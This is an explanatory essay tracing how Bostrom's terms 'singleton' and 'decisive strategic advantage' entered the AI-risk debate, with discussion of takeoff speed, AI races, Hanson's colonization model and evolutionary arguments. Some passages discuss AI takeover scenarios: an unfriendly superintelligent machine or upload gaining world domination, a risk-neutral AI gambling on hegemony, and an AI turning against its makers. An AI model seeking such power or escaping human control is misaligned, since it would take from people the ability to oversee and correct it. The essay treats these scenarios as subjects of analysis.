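# How "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage" entered the debate on AI risk, 2006 to 2014

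## The question the two terms answer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate on AI risk the terms "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage". Both bear on whether the first to build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, could end up deciding the future for everyone. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

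"Singleton" appeared in print in 2002, in the appendix to a paper on threats to humanity's future. Bostrom (2005) then explained the term in *What is a Singleton?*, a note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006. "Decisive strategic advantage" comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, credits him with coining it there. The idea is older, since the 2005 note already uses the phrases "decisive lead" and "decisive technological advantage".

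A singleton is a condition of the whole world, while a decisive strategic advantage is something that one party holds over the rest. Either can exist without the other. States could merge peacefully into a democratic world republic, one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton, even if none of them could ever have conquered the others. A party could also hold a decisive strategic advantage and not use it.

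The worry that links the two terms is older than either text. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a catalogue of ways humanity could go extinct or waste its potential, includes a case in which a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. If the machine arises suddenly and becomes powerful enough to take over the world, the future may reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers. The case assumes that the machine can take over, that the group wants it to, and that the resulting regime is stable.

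### Capacity, use and duration

Those assumptions correspond to three smaller questions. Could one agent gain the ability to dominate the world? Would it use that ability? Would its rule last? Answering yes to one does not settle the others, and later texts sometimes move from one question to the next without marking the shift.

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a convenient test case. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post in an online reading group, readers of Bostrom's book argued over whether the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Joshua Fox thought it might have, had it attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another commenter, Lumifer, doubted it, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army, and most of its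 manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would hardly have crippled it.

Another commenter, Larks, suggested that the United States would probably not have used its advantage if the odds of global hegemony and of destruction were even, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept that gamble. Keeping the advantage would have been harder still, because a victorious United States would have had to stop every other country from building a bomb, indefinitely, with the police methods of the 1940s. Grace added a point about the word "whoever" in the original question. The United States was already a large fraction of the world, and a small group would have found the same route much more difficult.

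Decisive strategic advantage is about capacity, and how much capacity it takes depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient today. It also suggests that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, since it may require safety from "existing or future attacks". If the advantage must hold against future attacks, then duration is part of capacity, and an agent that could conquer everyone this year but would lose control next year never had a decisive advantage. On a looser reading, the agent had the advantage and then lost it.

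The idea of a singleton involves duration more directly. Bostrom's definition includes the ability to prevent any threat to the singleton's supremacy, from inside or outside. How long a singleton could keep that ability is an empirical question about technology, and he claims only that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough.

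Neither term covers whether the leader uses its advantage. In the 2005 note, Bostrom writes that an agency with a decisive lead "could" use its technological superiority to keep others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security. From this he judges a singleton to be a plausible outcome. A reader who accepts that an agency could gain such a lead still needs a reason to think it would act on it, and the note gives little beyond that mention of security. The 2002 catalogue is more explicit that the outcome depends on what the leader wants. In one of its scenarios, an upload (a computer emulation of a particular person's mind) becomes vastly more intelligent than everyone else. Bostrom writes that it might stop other people from uploading if it is bent on doing so.

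### How fast, and who is left

Most of the argument over capacity has been an argument about speed, and it has its own vocabulary.

In the 2014 book, a *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is useless at everything else. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), was stricter. It required a system that "drastically outperforms the best present-day humans in every way", including in wisdom and social skills. He did not specify how the system would be built, allowing for simulated neural networks, drugs that enhance human brains, or large computer networks, and he put the chance of success within forty years above 50 percent. Both definitions concern performance and include no particular goal, which is one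 reason why a separate argument is needed about how a superintelligence would use its abilities.

An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that comes from machines improving machines. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In the upload scenario in *Existential Risks*, people first make an emulated mind smarter by running it faster, adding computing resources or streamlining its architecture. Beyond some point the mind can work out further improvements to itself, and each improved version is better at that work than the last. If the process is sudden, one mind reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else remains at roughly the human level.

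*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the reading group's summary of the chapter on the subject, gives Bostrom's three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind them stands a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

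Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects effort to rise once machines reach human level, because success attracts money and attention, and he thinks recalcitrance may well fall. The system then reaches what he calls the crossover, the point past which its own work drives most of its improvement. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not exclude a slow one.

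Grace illustrated the crossover with Google. If the company makes finding things on the internet 10 percent faster, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their time at work searching, they save 0.05 percent of their working time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last, and feedback that weak takes a very long time to matter. If Google's products also drove its employees' cars, planned their meals and organized their thoughts, a 10 percent gain across all of them might make the staff close to 10 percent more productive, and the feedback would begin to matter. Grace did not accept Bostrom's argument as she reconstructed it. She thought its most controversial step was the assumption that heavy effort before the crossover either produces explosive growth by itself or brings the crossover close.

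The length of the takeoff matters relative to the *lag*, the time by which the second project trails the leading one. If the lag is six months and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before its rival starts. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, the rival stays half a year behind, and both projects and every government watching have decades to copy, trade or intervene. Much of the present-day disagreement is about how the takeoff compares with the lag. The Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, published a commentary sceptical that an American laboratory could win a decisive strategic advantage over China, on the ground that China is behind in AI "but not by years". This objection is strong if the takeoff lasts several years but weak if it lasts a few days, since even a one-month lag would then be too long.

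A *multipolar outcome* is a world in which several independent powers remain after advanced AI arrives. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described one in a talk at Stanford in October 2007, part of which a member of the reading group transcribed under Grace's post. He thought humans would probably be unable to monitor machines that think faster than they do, but that machines could monitor each other. He hoped for a large ecology of AIs and people under a shared constitution, in which every member would have an interest in stopping violators.

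Omohundro's constitution is hard to classify. Bostrom counts a universal, self-enforcing moral code as a singleton, provided that it produces coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. The constitution would meet that condition if it bound its members tightly enough. Whether a world is multipolar therefore depends on whether anything above its separate minds can settle their conflicts, not on how many minds there are.

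The best-known image from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also fits both outcomes. It compares humanity's position to that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. But the humans who rule the gorillas' world are divided among some two hundred states that quarrel with one another, and the gorillas still have no say in the result. The comparison supports the claim that a more intelligent species would hold the power, but it does not show that a single agent would hold it.

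### The people and the texts

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in 2024. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, became the most persistent critic of the idea that one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson's main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Carl Shulman worked with both institutes and wrote about AI races and about when an AI might turn against its makers. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, was the lead author of a formal model of an AI race.

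The people in this debate were a small circle, and some had been arguing for years before they published papers. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves fifteen messages from the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for technological optimists. Four are by Hanson and two by Yudkowsky, whose better-known debate took place ten years later. Bostrom also wrote to the list that month. Much of the early criticism of his ideas thus came from people who already shared his premises about what machines might do.

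The main texts, in order:

- September 1998: Bostrom's post *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a reply to Yudkowsky, gives an early definition of a singleton and defines the "singleton thesis" as the claim that a permanent one will form in the non-distant future.
- November 1998: Bostrom (1998) tells the list that he is still looking for a really good definition.
- 1998: Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* models a wasteful race to colonize space, which Bostrom later cites as a reason to want a singleton.
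- 2002: *Existential Risks* introduces the singleton in an appendix, as a possible defence against harmful evolution.
- 2004: Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* develops that evolutionary argument (his own later reference gives the year as 2005).
- 2006: *What is a Singleton?* appears in the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations*.
- 2008: Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* bring motives and sudden gains in capability into the academic discussion.
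- November 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky begin their blog debate on the 12th, with a post by Hanson; they meet again in person in 2011.
- 2009: Shulman's *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* considers rivalry between states over AI.
- 2010: Shulman's *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* asks when an AI would attack and when it would cooperate.
- 2012: Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
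- 2013: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman circulate *Racing to the Precipice*, their race model, and Yudkowsky publishes a technical report on the dynamics of takeoff.
- 2014: *Superintelligence* appears, Hanson reviews it, and the reading group reaches the chapter on decisive strategic advantage on 28 October.
- 2016: *Racing to the Precipice* appears in the journal *AI & Society*.

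## The singleton: how the concept was defined, 1998 to 2006

In September 1998, on the Extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky credited Bostrom with the idea of a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom replied that the phrase could mislead, because a singleton might choose to run a tooth-and-claw ecology inside its own borders. He gave an early definition of a singleton as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physical nature and its own standards constrain its behaviour.

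Two months later, on 22 November, Bostrom (1998) was less sure and still had no definition that satisfied him. He thought he might finish a paper on the subject over Christmas and meanwhile offered some remarks. He wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds, including human ones. The idea had "more to do with global efficiency", so the singleton hypothesis was incompatible with the wasteful race to colonize space that Hanson had modelled. The hypothesis did not specify what the efficiency was for. A singleton could adopt any of a large number of goals, including letting everyone pursue their own aims without coercion.

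These remarks do not quite match the September definition. A despot with no rivals faces no external competition, even if he runs the planet inefficiently. Rival powers that bargained well enough to avoid all waste would be globally efficient but would still have competitors. Bostrom did not choose between the two ideas in 1998, and both remain in the published version.

Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, saw a problem with the concept. McCluskey (1998) proposed the name "noncoercive world government" and added that if the words sounded odd together, this probably reflected the difficulty of satisfying all of Bostrom's desires. He seems to have meant Bostrom's requirements for the concept. Bostrom apparently took him to mean the desires of the inhabitants, and replied the same day that a person can be free from coercion without getting everything they want. He wrote that if people existed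 as uploads, a singleton could make them physically unable to hurt each other, to steal, or to stop others by force from joining communities of their choice. This works for uploads because their surroundings are software. A singleton that ruled people with bodies would presumably still need police, so McCluskey's doubt still applies to them.

In 2002 Bostrom used the word in a different argument, in the appendix to *Existential Risks*. He reasoned in eleven steps about evolution among future minds, offering this as a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof. In the tenth step he concluded that a society could protect valuable but unproductive ways of life only if no other society was free to outcompete it, which might require having only one independent agent at the highest level of organization. He called such an organization a singleton. The phrase about a highest level does not appear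 in the 1998 posts, but he kept using it after 2002.

The same paper also describes two worse outcomes that would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, though in 2002 he used the word only for the remedy. In one, a religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to permanently block progress. In the other, an intolerant world government realizes only a small part of what the future could hold.

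### Two powers and a boundary

Bostrom eventually published a seven-page note on the subject. In a footnote, he describes it as a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002, but he doesn't say where. They probably appeared in the appendix.

He took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. His definition keeps the appendix's one agent at the highest level, now as the "decision-making agency" at the top of a world order, and lists two of its powers:

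1. It can prevent anyone, inside or outside, from threatening its survival or its supremacy.
2. It can control the main features of its domain effectively, for instance by taxing people and dividing up territory.

A world government that could lose a civil war to a breakaway army would lack the first power. The second concerns ability, so a singleton might levy no taxes and leave every border in place, provided that it could do otherwise. The United Nations has neither power. Bostrom introduces the list with "among its powers would be", and it is not clear whether he means that an agency must have both powers to count as a singleton or only that any single top agency could be expected to have them. The difference hardly matters for a world state, but it does for some of his stranger examples.

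The "world" in "world order" can be larger than the planet. Bostrom writes that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not count as one if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. He gives no reason, but one follows from the definition. If one government ruled the Earth and its settlement on Mars declared independence, there would be two agencies with nobody above them. The settlers could build weapons that the government might be unable to stop, and the two could race each other for the asteroids. If the settlement stayed under Earth's authority, the singleton would survive. By the same logic, a singleton could lose its status if better spacecraft brought a distant civilization within reach, even with no political change at home.

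### From world republic to moral code

Two of the examples in the note are political, a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, and two are minds. A friendly superintelligent machine would be a singleton if it were powerful enough that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans, and so would a transcending upload that achieved world domination. An unfriendly machine with the same power would also qualify.

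The remaining two examples have no ruler. In one of them, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. He had considered such convergence years earlier in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, which discusses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilizations when there are so many planets on which they might have arisen. One solution he considered was that advanced civilizations all build superintelligences, which all discover the same sound reason against colonizing indiscriminately. He called the general idea the strong convergence hypothesis. The same essay includes a story, which he called "somewhat ludicrous", about a religion that uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its followers and win converts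 until it dominates the Earth. That world would also be a singleton under the later definition, since the concept depends little on how the agreement came about.

Shared values do not always produce a single agency, though. Two cultures that each valued their own security above everything else would in one sense share a value, but it would lead them to arm against each other. Bostrom's example works only if everyone wants the same state of the world, and even then they could quarrel over how to reach it. He does not discuss these cases. Nor does he say what would stop a later generation from dropping the common values, and without a mechanism for that it is hard to see how this singleton could prevent internal threats.

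The self-enforcing moral code spreads because it requires its followers to treat other followers better than outsiders. If one trader in a hundred follows it, an outsider loses very little, but if ninety do, an outsider gets worse terms from nine partners out of ten and has a selfish reason to join. Past some point the code spreads until everyone has adopted it. This requires that people can see who complies and penalize those who do not. A universal rule against theft would not be enough to make a singleton, because it gives no guidance on arms races.

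Bostrom warns against picturing a singleton as a large bureaucracy. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its policy. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as basic security. It might also use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. Here Bostrom builds on the point he had made to Yudkowsky about competition inside a singleton.

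He argues that the six examples share the ability to solve global coordination problems, which no party can solve alone even when all would gain from a solution. An intelligent species that acquires this ability may develop very differently in the long run from one that never does. This is why he puts a dictatorship and a moral code under one heading. Global efficiency, which he described in 1998 as the mark of a singleton, is now something that a singleton makes possible.

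### What a singleton could solve

Bostrom lists four such problems. The first is dangerous arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. They include races in future weapons based on nanotechnology, the construction of machines at the scale of molecules. He had explained the danger more fully in *Existential Risks*, reporting an argument that nanotechnology would be less stable than nuclear weapons because each rival would have a dominant incentive to keep building up its arms and, in a crisis, to strike first. A single agency at the top would have no rival to outbuild or strike.

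The next problem is a race to colonize space that uses up resources everyone could have shared, which Hanson's model predicts without a singleton. Another is undesirable evolution, which the 2002 appendix discusses and *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) examines at greater length. A singleton could steer evolution away from the worst outcomes by changing which traits and ways of life succeed.

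The last item on the list is extreme inequality. A state, an elite group or an individual might obtain "a decisive technological advantage" and use it to harm the rest of humanity or to seize enormous resources. The item is odd because such a group might itself form a singleton, as Bostrom notes in parentheses. His point is that a singleton that existed before the breakthrough could have shared the benefits more fairly than the group that made it.

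Bostrom claims only that problems like these "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top. The strength of that claim depends on how broadly one reads his definition of a singleton. Suppose the great powers end an arms race with a treaty whose inspections and penalties make cheating unprofitable. The treaty looks much like a self-enforcing code. If it therefore counts as a singleton, Bostrom's claim is true by definition, but if it doesn't, because the signatories still set their own taxes and defend their own borders, it is a counterexample for at least one of the four problems. The note does not settle which reading is right. The case for wanting a singleton is much stronger on the broad reading, because a singleton then requires far less than a world state.

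### The case against

A singleton able to solve these problems might not use that ability well, and Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. States go bad too, but when a singleton goes bad "a whole civilization goes bad". A divided world limits the damage from a failing state, because competitors overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, technology and science seep in from abroad, and more successful societies give its reformers a model.

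East Germany illustrates most of these. Millions of its citizens left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, those who stayed could watch West German television, and in 1990 the country joined West Germany. If East Germany had been the whole world, its citizens would have had no other country to leave for or to watch on television.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies and regional diversity to reduce this hazard. That helps if the singleton stagnates or makes honest mistakes, but much less if it turns malicious, because the diversity lasts only as long as the agency at the top allows it. In 2002 he had feared world governments kept stable by surveillance and mind control, and by 2005 he counted both among the technologies that might help a singleton form.

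Bostrom adds two drawbacks that do not depend on the singleton being bad. First, some types would need extra layers of bureaucracy. Whether the inefficiency would outweigh the gains from coordination depends on the type, the technology, and how severe the problems are. Second, creating a singleton could be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to do it by force against opponents with significant power. Trying to prevent one could also be dangerous. In the earlier *Existential Risks*, he had defended pressure and, if persuasion failed, a preemptive strike against states that refused to join in controlling a nanotechnology that would otherwise probably destroy humanity. He said the intervention should be no greater than necessary, which would stop well short of world government.

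The note does not weigh the advantages of a singleton against the disadvantages. The advantages it lists belong to singletons "of a good type" and the main disadvantage to bad ones, so weighing them would require estimating how likely each type is, which Bostrom does not do. In the abstract for the journal version, he gave the reason for favouring a good singleton but left out the disadvantages.

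### The singleton hypothesis and the historical trend

The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question and thinks it more likely true than not. It is weaker than his singleton thesis of September 1998, which predicted a permanent singleton in the non-distant future, because it has no deadline and he now treats permanence as a separate possibility. Without a deadline, only extinction or a dispersal too wide for a single agency ever to form could refute the hypothesis. Many arrangements also count as singletons, so it could come true in many ways, and for both reasons Bostrom's estimate is less bold than it sounds.

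His first evidence is historical. People have organized themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's multinational organizations, regional alliances and international governance structures. He cites Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* for this trend and says that extrapolating it "points to the creation of a singleton".

Bands, chiefdoms, city-states and nation states could each be the highest authority over their members, but the multinational organizations and alliances that come later in the sequence mostly work alongside states or with their permission. Whether the world is approaching a single agency at the highest level should therefore be judged by the number of agencies with no authority above them. That number has fallen enormously over the past ten thousand years, but it has risen since 1945 because empires broke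 up. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193.

Whether the falling number of political units ever reaches one depends on why units merged, which Bostrom does not discuss in the note. If bands and cities merged mainly for fear of larger neighbours, the pressure to merge weakens as fewer neighbours remain, and a world state would be the first state with no outside enemy to hold it together. If they merged mainly for the gains from cooperation, the pressure continues, because whoever solves the four problems on Bostrom's list stands to gain a lot.

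He had also given a reason for caution about such trends in the first step of the 2002 appendix, where he warned against inferring from life on Earth that evolution always leads to complexity. Anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where it did, so the single observed case is weak evidence. The history of societies is better evidence in one respect, because people in Eurasia and in the Americas went from bands to empires independently. But no society has taken the last step, to a singleton, which is the step the hypothesis is about. The trend makes a world of fewer and larger powers somewhat more likely, but it is weak evidence for a world with exactly one.

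The note's political evidence is similarly limited. Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow if the coordination problems become more salient, and he thinks a catastrophe could speed this up, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Those cases show that disasters can push states to build institutions, but they are not examples of states giving up final authority. He also allows that "enlightened resistance" could prevent a singleton if its costs and risks outweigh its benefits.

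Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence might make a singleton easier to create. Cryptography might make it harder, particularly as more of life moves online, because it hides people's dealings from a central authority. Bostrom limits this point to singletons that rely on strong centralized control, but it may also apply to the self-enforcing moral code he describes, which requires people to see who is complying.

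### A lead without a measure

Bostrom's strongest route to a singleton does not depend on the historical trend. An agency that gained a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could turn a world of some two hundred states into a singleton even if those states had not been growing closer together.

He defines neither this phrase nor the "decisive technological advantage" of the inequality problem, and uses them to describe different abilities. The holder of the advantage harms the rest of humanity or takes its resources, while the agency with the lead could go further and prevent others from catching up. Britain in the age of the steam engine had a large enough lead to conquer territory on several continents, but not to keep its technology to itself. Its laws forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater left for the United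 States in 1789 anyway and helped set up mechanized spinning there.

The note leaves open how large a lead must be, how long it must last, and whether superiority in one field is enough. One possible measure, suggested by the definition of a singleton, is whether the lead gives its holder the power to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A decisive lead would then already include the first of the singleton's two powers, and Bostrom would mainly need to show that the holder would use it. If he meant something weaker, such as being well ahead in one very important technology, the step from the lead to the singleton needs more argument than the single sentence he gives it.

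## The evolutionary argument for a singleton

Of the four problems that Bostrom thought a singleton might solve, he worked out undesirable evolution in the most detail. *The Future of Human Evolution* circulated as a draft in May 2001 and appeared in a book in 2004, so the appendix to the 2002 catalogue may summarize an argument he had already written. The version now on his website is a later revision that cites work up to 2009, and its abstract differs by one word from the abstract in the journal printing, so a phrase quoted from it may have been written after 2004.

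Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has produced consciousness, language and longer, richer lives, so people can trust it to go on improving things. He objects that past success may have been luck, since the one planet people can observe is weak evidence, a point he also makes in the 2002 appendix. He adds that even if progress was nearly inevitable until now, the conditions behind it may not last.

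The paper is about the second objection. Bostrom asks whether life could keep becoming more complex and intelligent while everything people value disappeared. He sets aside sudden catastrophes and any decline into simplicity.

### The outsourcers and the drudges

He describes two ways this could happen. "The Mindless Outsourcers" begins with uploads that copy themselves. Researchers then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different people. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so minds become more standardized. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Uploads that still do these things themselves are less efficient and are outcompeted over time.

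A rich and capable society could eventually contain no one whose welfare matters, if the working units of its economy are all much smaller or much larger than a mind. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society". Few people think that a corporation feels anything beyond what its employees feel, or that a surgeon wrongs a piece of brain tissue by removing it. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided that the machines are conscious.

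The scenario depends on how large an efficient unit is. If an arithmetic module works well only when engineers tailor it to the language module beside it, the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. Economists ask a similar question about firms, which keep some tasks in-house because buying them on the market has its own costs. Bostrom cites that literature but does not apply it. He claims only that nobody has a compelling reason to be confident that human-sized minds will remain competitive. That is enough to answer the Panglossian view, but it doesn't establish how likely the scenario is.

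In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers remain conscious, but the most competitive of them do nothing except repetitive labour, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, love, games and friendship survived because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors leave descendants, and those dispositions may not help in a different environment.

### Why present habits are a poor guide

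People today have fun, and most are not trying to outbreed their neighbours. Bostrom attributes this to an evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and an attachment to children rather than a wish for reproductive success as such, and contraception has separated sex from reproduction. If technology and society stood still for long enough, people with a strong aversion to contraception would probably come to predominate. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

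Uploads would also remove the biological limits. A copy is an adult from the start, and Bostrom suggests that an upload population could double in days. A single upload that doubled every ten days would have about 70 billion copies after a year. Average income rises only while output grows faster than population, so unlimited copying would push incomes down towards subsistence, and a welfare programme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would go bankrupt. Copies living near subsistence could spend little on anything that did not earn them income.

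Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives another reason not to extrapolate from the present. Competition needs time to replace one way of life with another, and for the past few centuries technology has changed too fast for that. If technological change slows or stops, competition will have enough time. His example is the spread of agriculture. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. After thousands of years almost everyone farmed, though probably few people would have chosen the change. This supports Bostrom's claim that competition can make lives worse. It gives weaker support to the idea that competition could empty lives of everything worthwhile, since farmers still danced and told jokes.

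One might hope that dancing and jokes will last because they are wasteful. Biologists explain many extravagant traits as signals that are hard to fake, such as the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can afford. Future beings may also need to prove their quality, and play or even consciousness might serve as the proof. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt:

- Much of the display in nature exists to attract mates, and uploads would not need any.
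- Better evidence may be available. A lender already trusts a bank statement more than a Rolex, and an auditor able to inspect a mind directly would make showing off unnecessary.
- Wasteful display need not be valuable in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

He does not rule out that display would preserve something good. He argues only that nobody should count on it.

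### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agents* for beings that remain conscious and keep up activities valued for their own sake, even when this makes them less competitive. Such agents could lose in two ways. Rivals could gradually take what they own until the eudaemonic agents die out, as happens when one species displaces another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, perhaps in growing numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero.

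Suppose eudaemonic agents make up 99 percent of a population and grow by 1 percent a year, while the other 1 percent, outsourcers, grow by 2 percent. The outsourcers overtake them after about 466 years. After 1,000 years the eudaemonic group is about 21,000 times larger than when it started, but makes up only about 0.5 percent of the population.

Bostrom considers this second kind of defeat a disaster too, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes. But if the outsourcers created their wealth through work that nobody else would have done, the eudaemonic agents have lost nothing. They do lose if the outsourcers got it by reaching unclaimed resources first. Bostrom seems to accept this distinction later in the paper, where he says that non-eudaemonic agents could be beneficial on balance if they made the total larger,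 even if they reduced the eudaemonic share.

In the very long run, though, most wealth probably depends on resources that a civilization must expand to reach. Bostrom notes that even if a civilization expanded at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, while an unconstrained population can grow exponentially. The two groups in the example therefore could not keep growing at those rates forever. Once the total levelled off, any further fall in the eudaemonic share would also be an absolute loss.

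### A race for unclaimed stars

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what happens when many parties race for resources that nobody owns. He wanted to know whether a wave of alien colonists could have passed this way and left the quiet sky that astronomers see.

In the model, colonists send out "seeds", which land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow a colony there and launch seeds of their own. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against ships moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The colonists' values differ or can change, no authority controls the colonies, and the wave has travelled for long enough that selection determines who is at its front. There, where every oasis is still free, the expected number of new colonies that each colony founds is

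G = R / (C × A)

R is the resources a colony has gathered when it launches, C is the resources needed for one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. A colony that stays longer before launching gathers more resources, and a smaller share of seeds survives a longer journey.

The colonists at the front belong to the lineage that covers the most distance per unit of time while at least replacing itself, which means keeping G at 1 or more. If each colony founded two others, some colonists could leave a little earlier, with fewer resources, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until G is exactly 1. At that point, a colony that launches a thousand seeds can expect to lose 999 of them.

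The same pressure makes colonists spend enormous resources on tougher seeds. If the danger is constant along the way and one plain seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger raises the odds to one in a million. A frontier colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each seed to halve the danger.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists left behind the front would hurry to catch up instead of building stable civilizations, if they kept the preferences of their ancestors at the front.

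The model supports Bostrom's argument because nobody in it has to start with bad values. Variation, independence and unowned resources are enough to put the fastest spenders in front, and a singleton could remove both the independence and the unowned resources. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how humanity's descendants treat the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

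The result also depends on there being many generations of colonists. *Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, points out that the hops in Hanson's model are short, which gives selection many generations to act. If ships crossed much longer distances in one flight, there would be few generations, and selection might favor different strategies. Hanson assumed fixed technology and left property rights and coordination among colonies to future research.

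### Preventing dangerous variants or changing what succeeds

If evolution is harmful by default, Bostrom sees only two ways to stop it. One is to prevent the dangerous variants. Uploads could avoid random mutation almost entirely by checking each copy against the original before running it. But new types could also arise when minds share modules, add new capacities, learn, or grow up. Ruling out all of these might require a static society that forbids experiment, which he thinks undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and there is no practical and ethical way to remove them. He calls prevention a "non-starter", except as an occasional supplement.

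The other option is to change the fitness function, the conditions that determine which traits help an agent to multiply. Laws and customs already affect it. A ban on outsourcing would be crude and expensive, since outsourcing is often the most productive way to get work done. Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidize minds that keep their eudaemonic character. He would not favour these minds in every niche, because other kinds of agent could be as useful to them as other species are to humans.

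He doubts that a free market alone would be enough. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob the others or buy favourable laws, and eudaemonic agents might change their values over time or have offspring who do not share them. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people might all want eudaemonic beings to exist in the far future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would spend the money on something else.

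Neither the tax nor the subsidy works for long if only one country adopts it. Suppose a country slows its growth to 1 percent a year for the sake of good lives, while a rival with a hundredth of its output grows at 2 percent. The rival catches up in less than 500 years. Selection within the country favours eudaemonic agents, but selection between countries works against the country itself. Its government may also foresee this and abandon the policy early. A singleton has no rivals, so it can give up some productivity without being selected against. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a singleton, which for him could also be an alliance or a self-enforcing moral code, can control evolution.

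Countries with long holidays and generous welfare have so far survived alongside harsher economies, which counts a little against the argument. But selection among modern states has had only a few generations to work, and none of these states competes with uploads.

### Does survival require a singleton?

The argument is conditional on the harmful course being the default, and Bostrom says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that it is. He also says the paper does not settle which policies to promote now, since a singleton could bring its own dangers. He considers how eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning a singleton.

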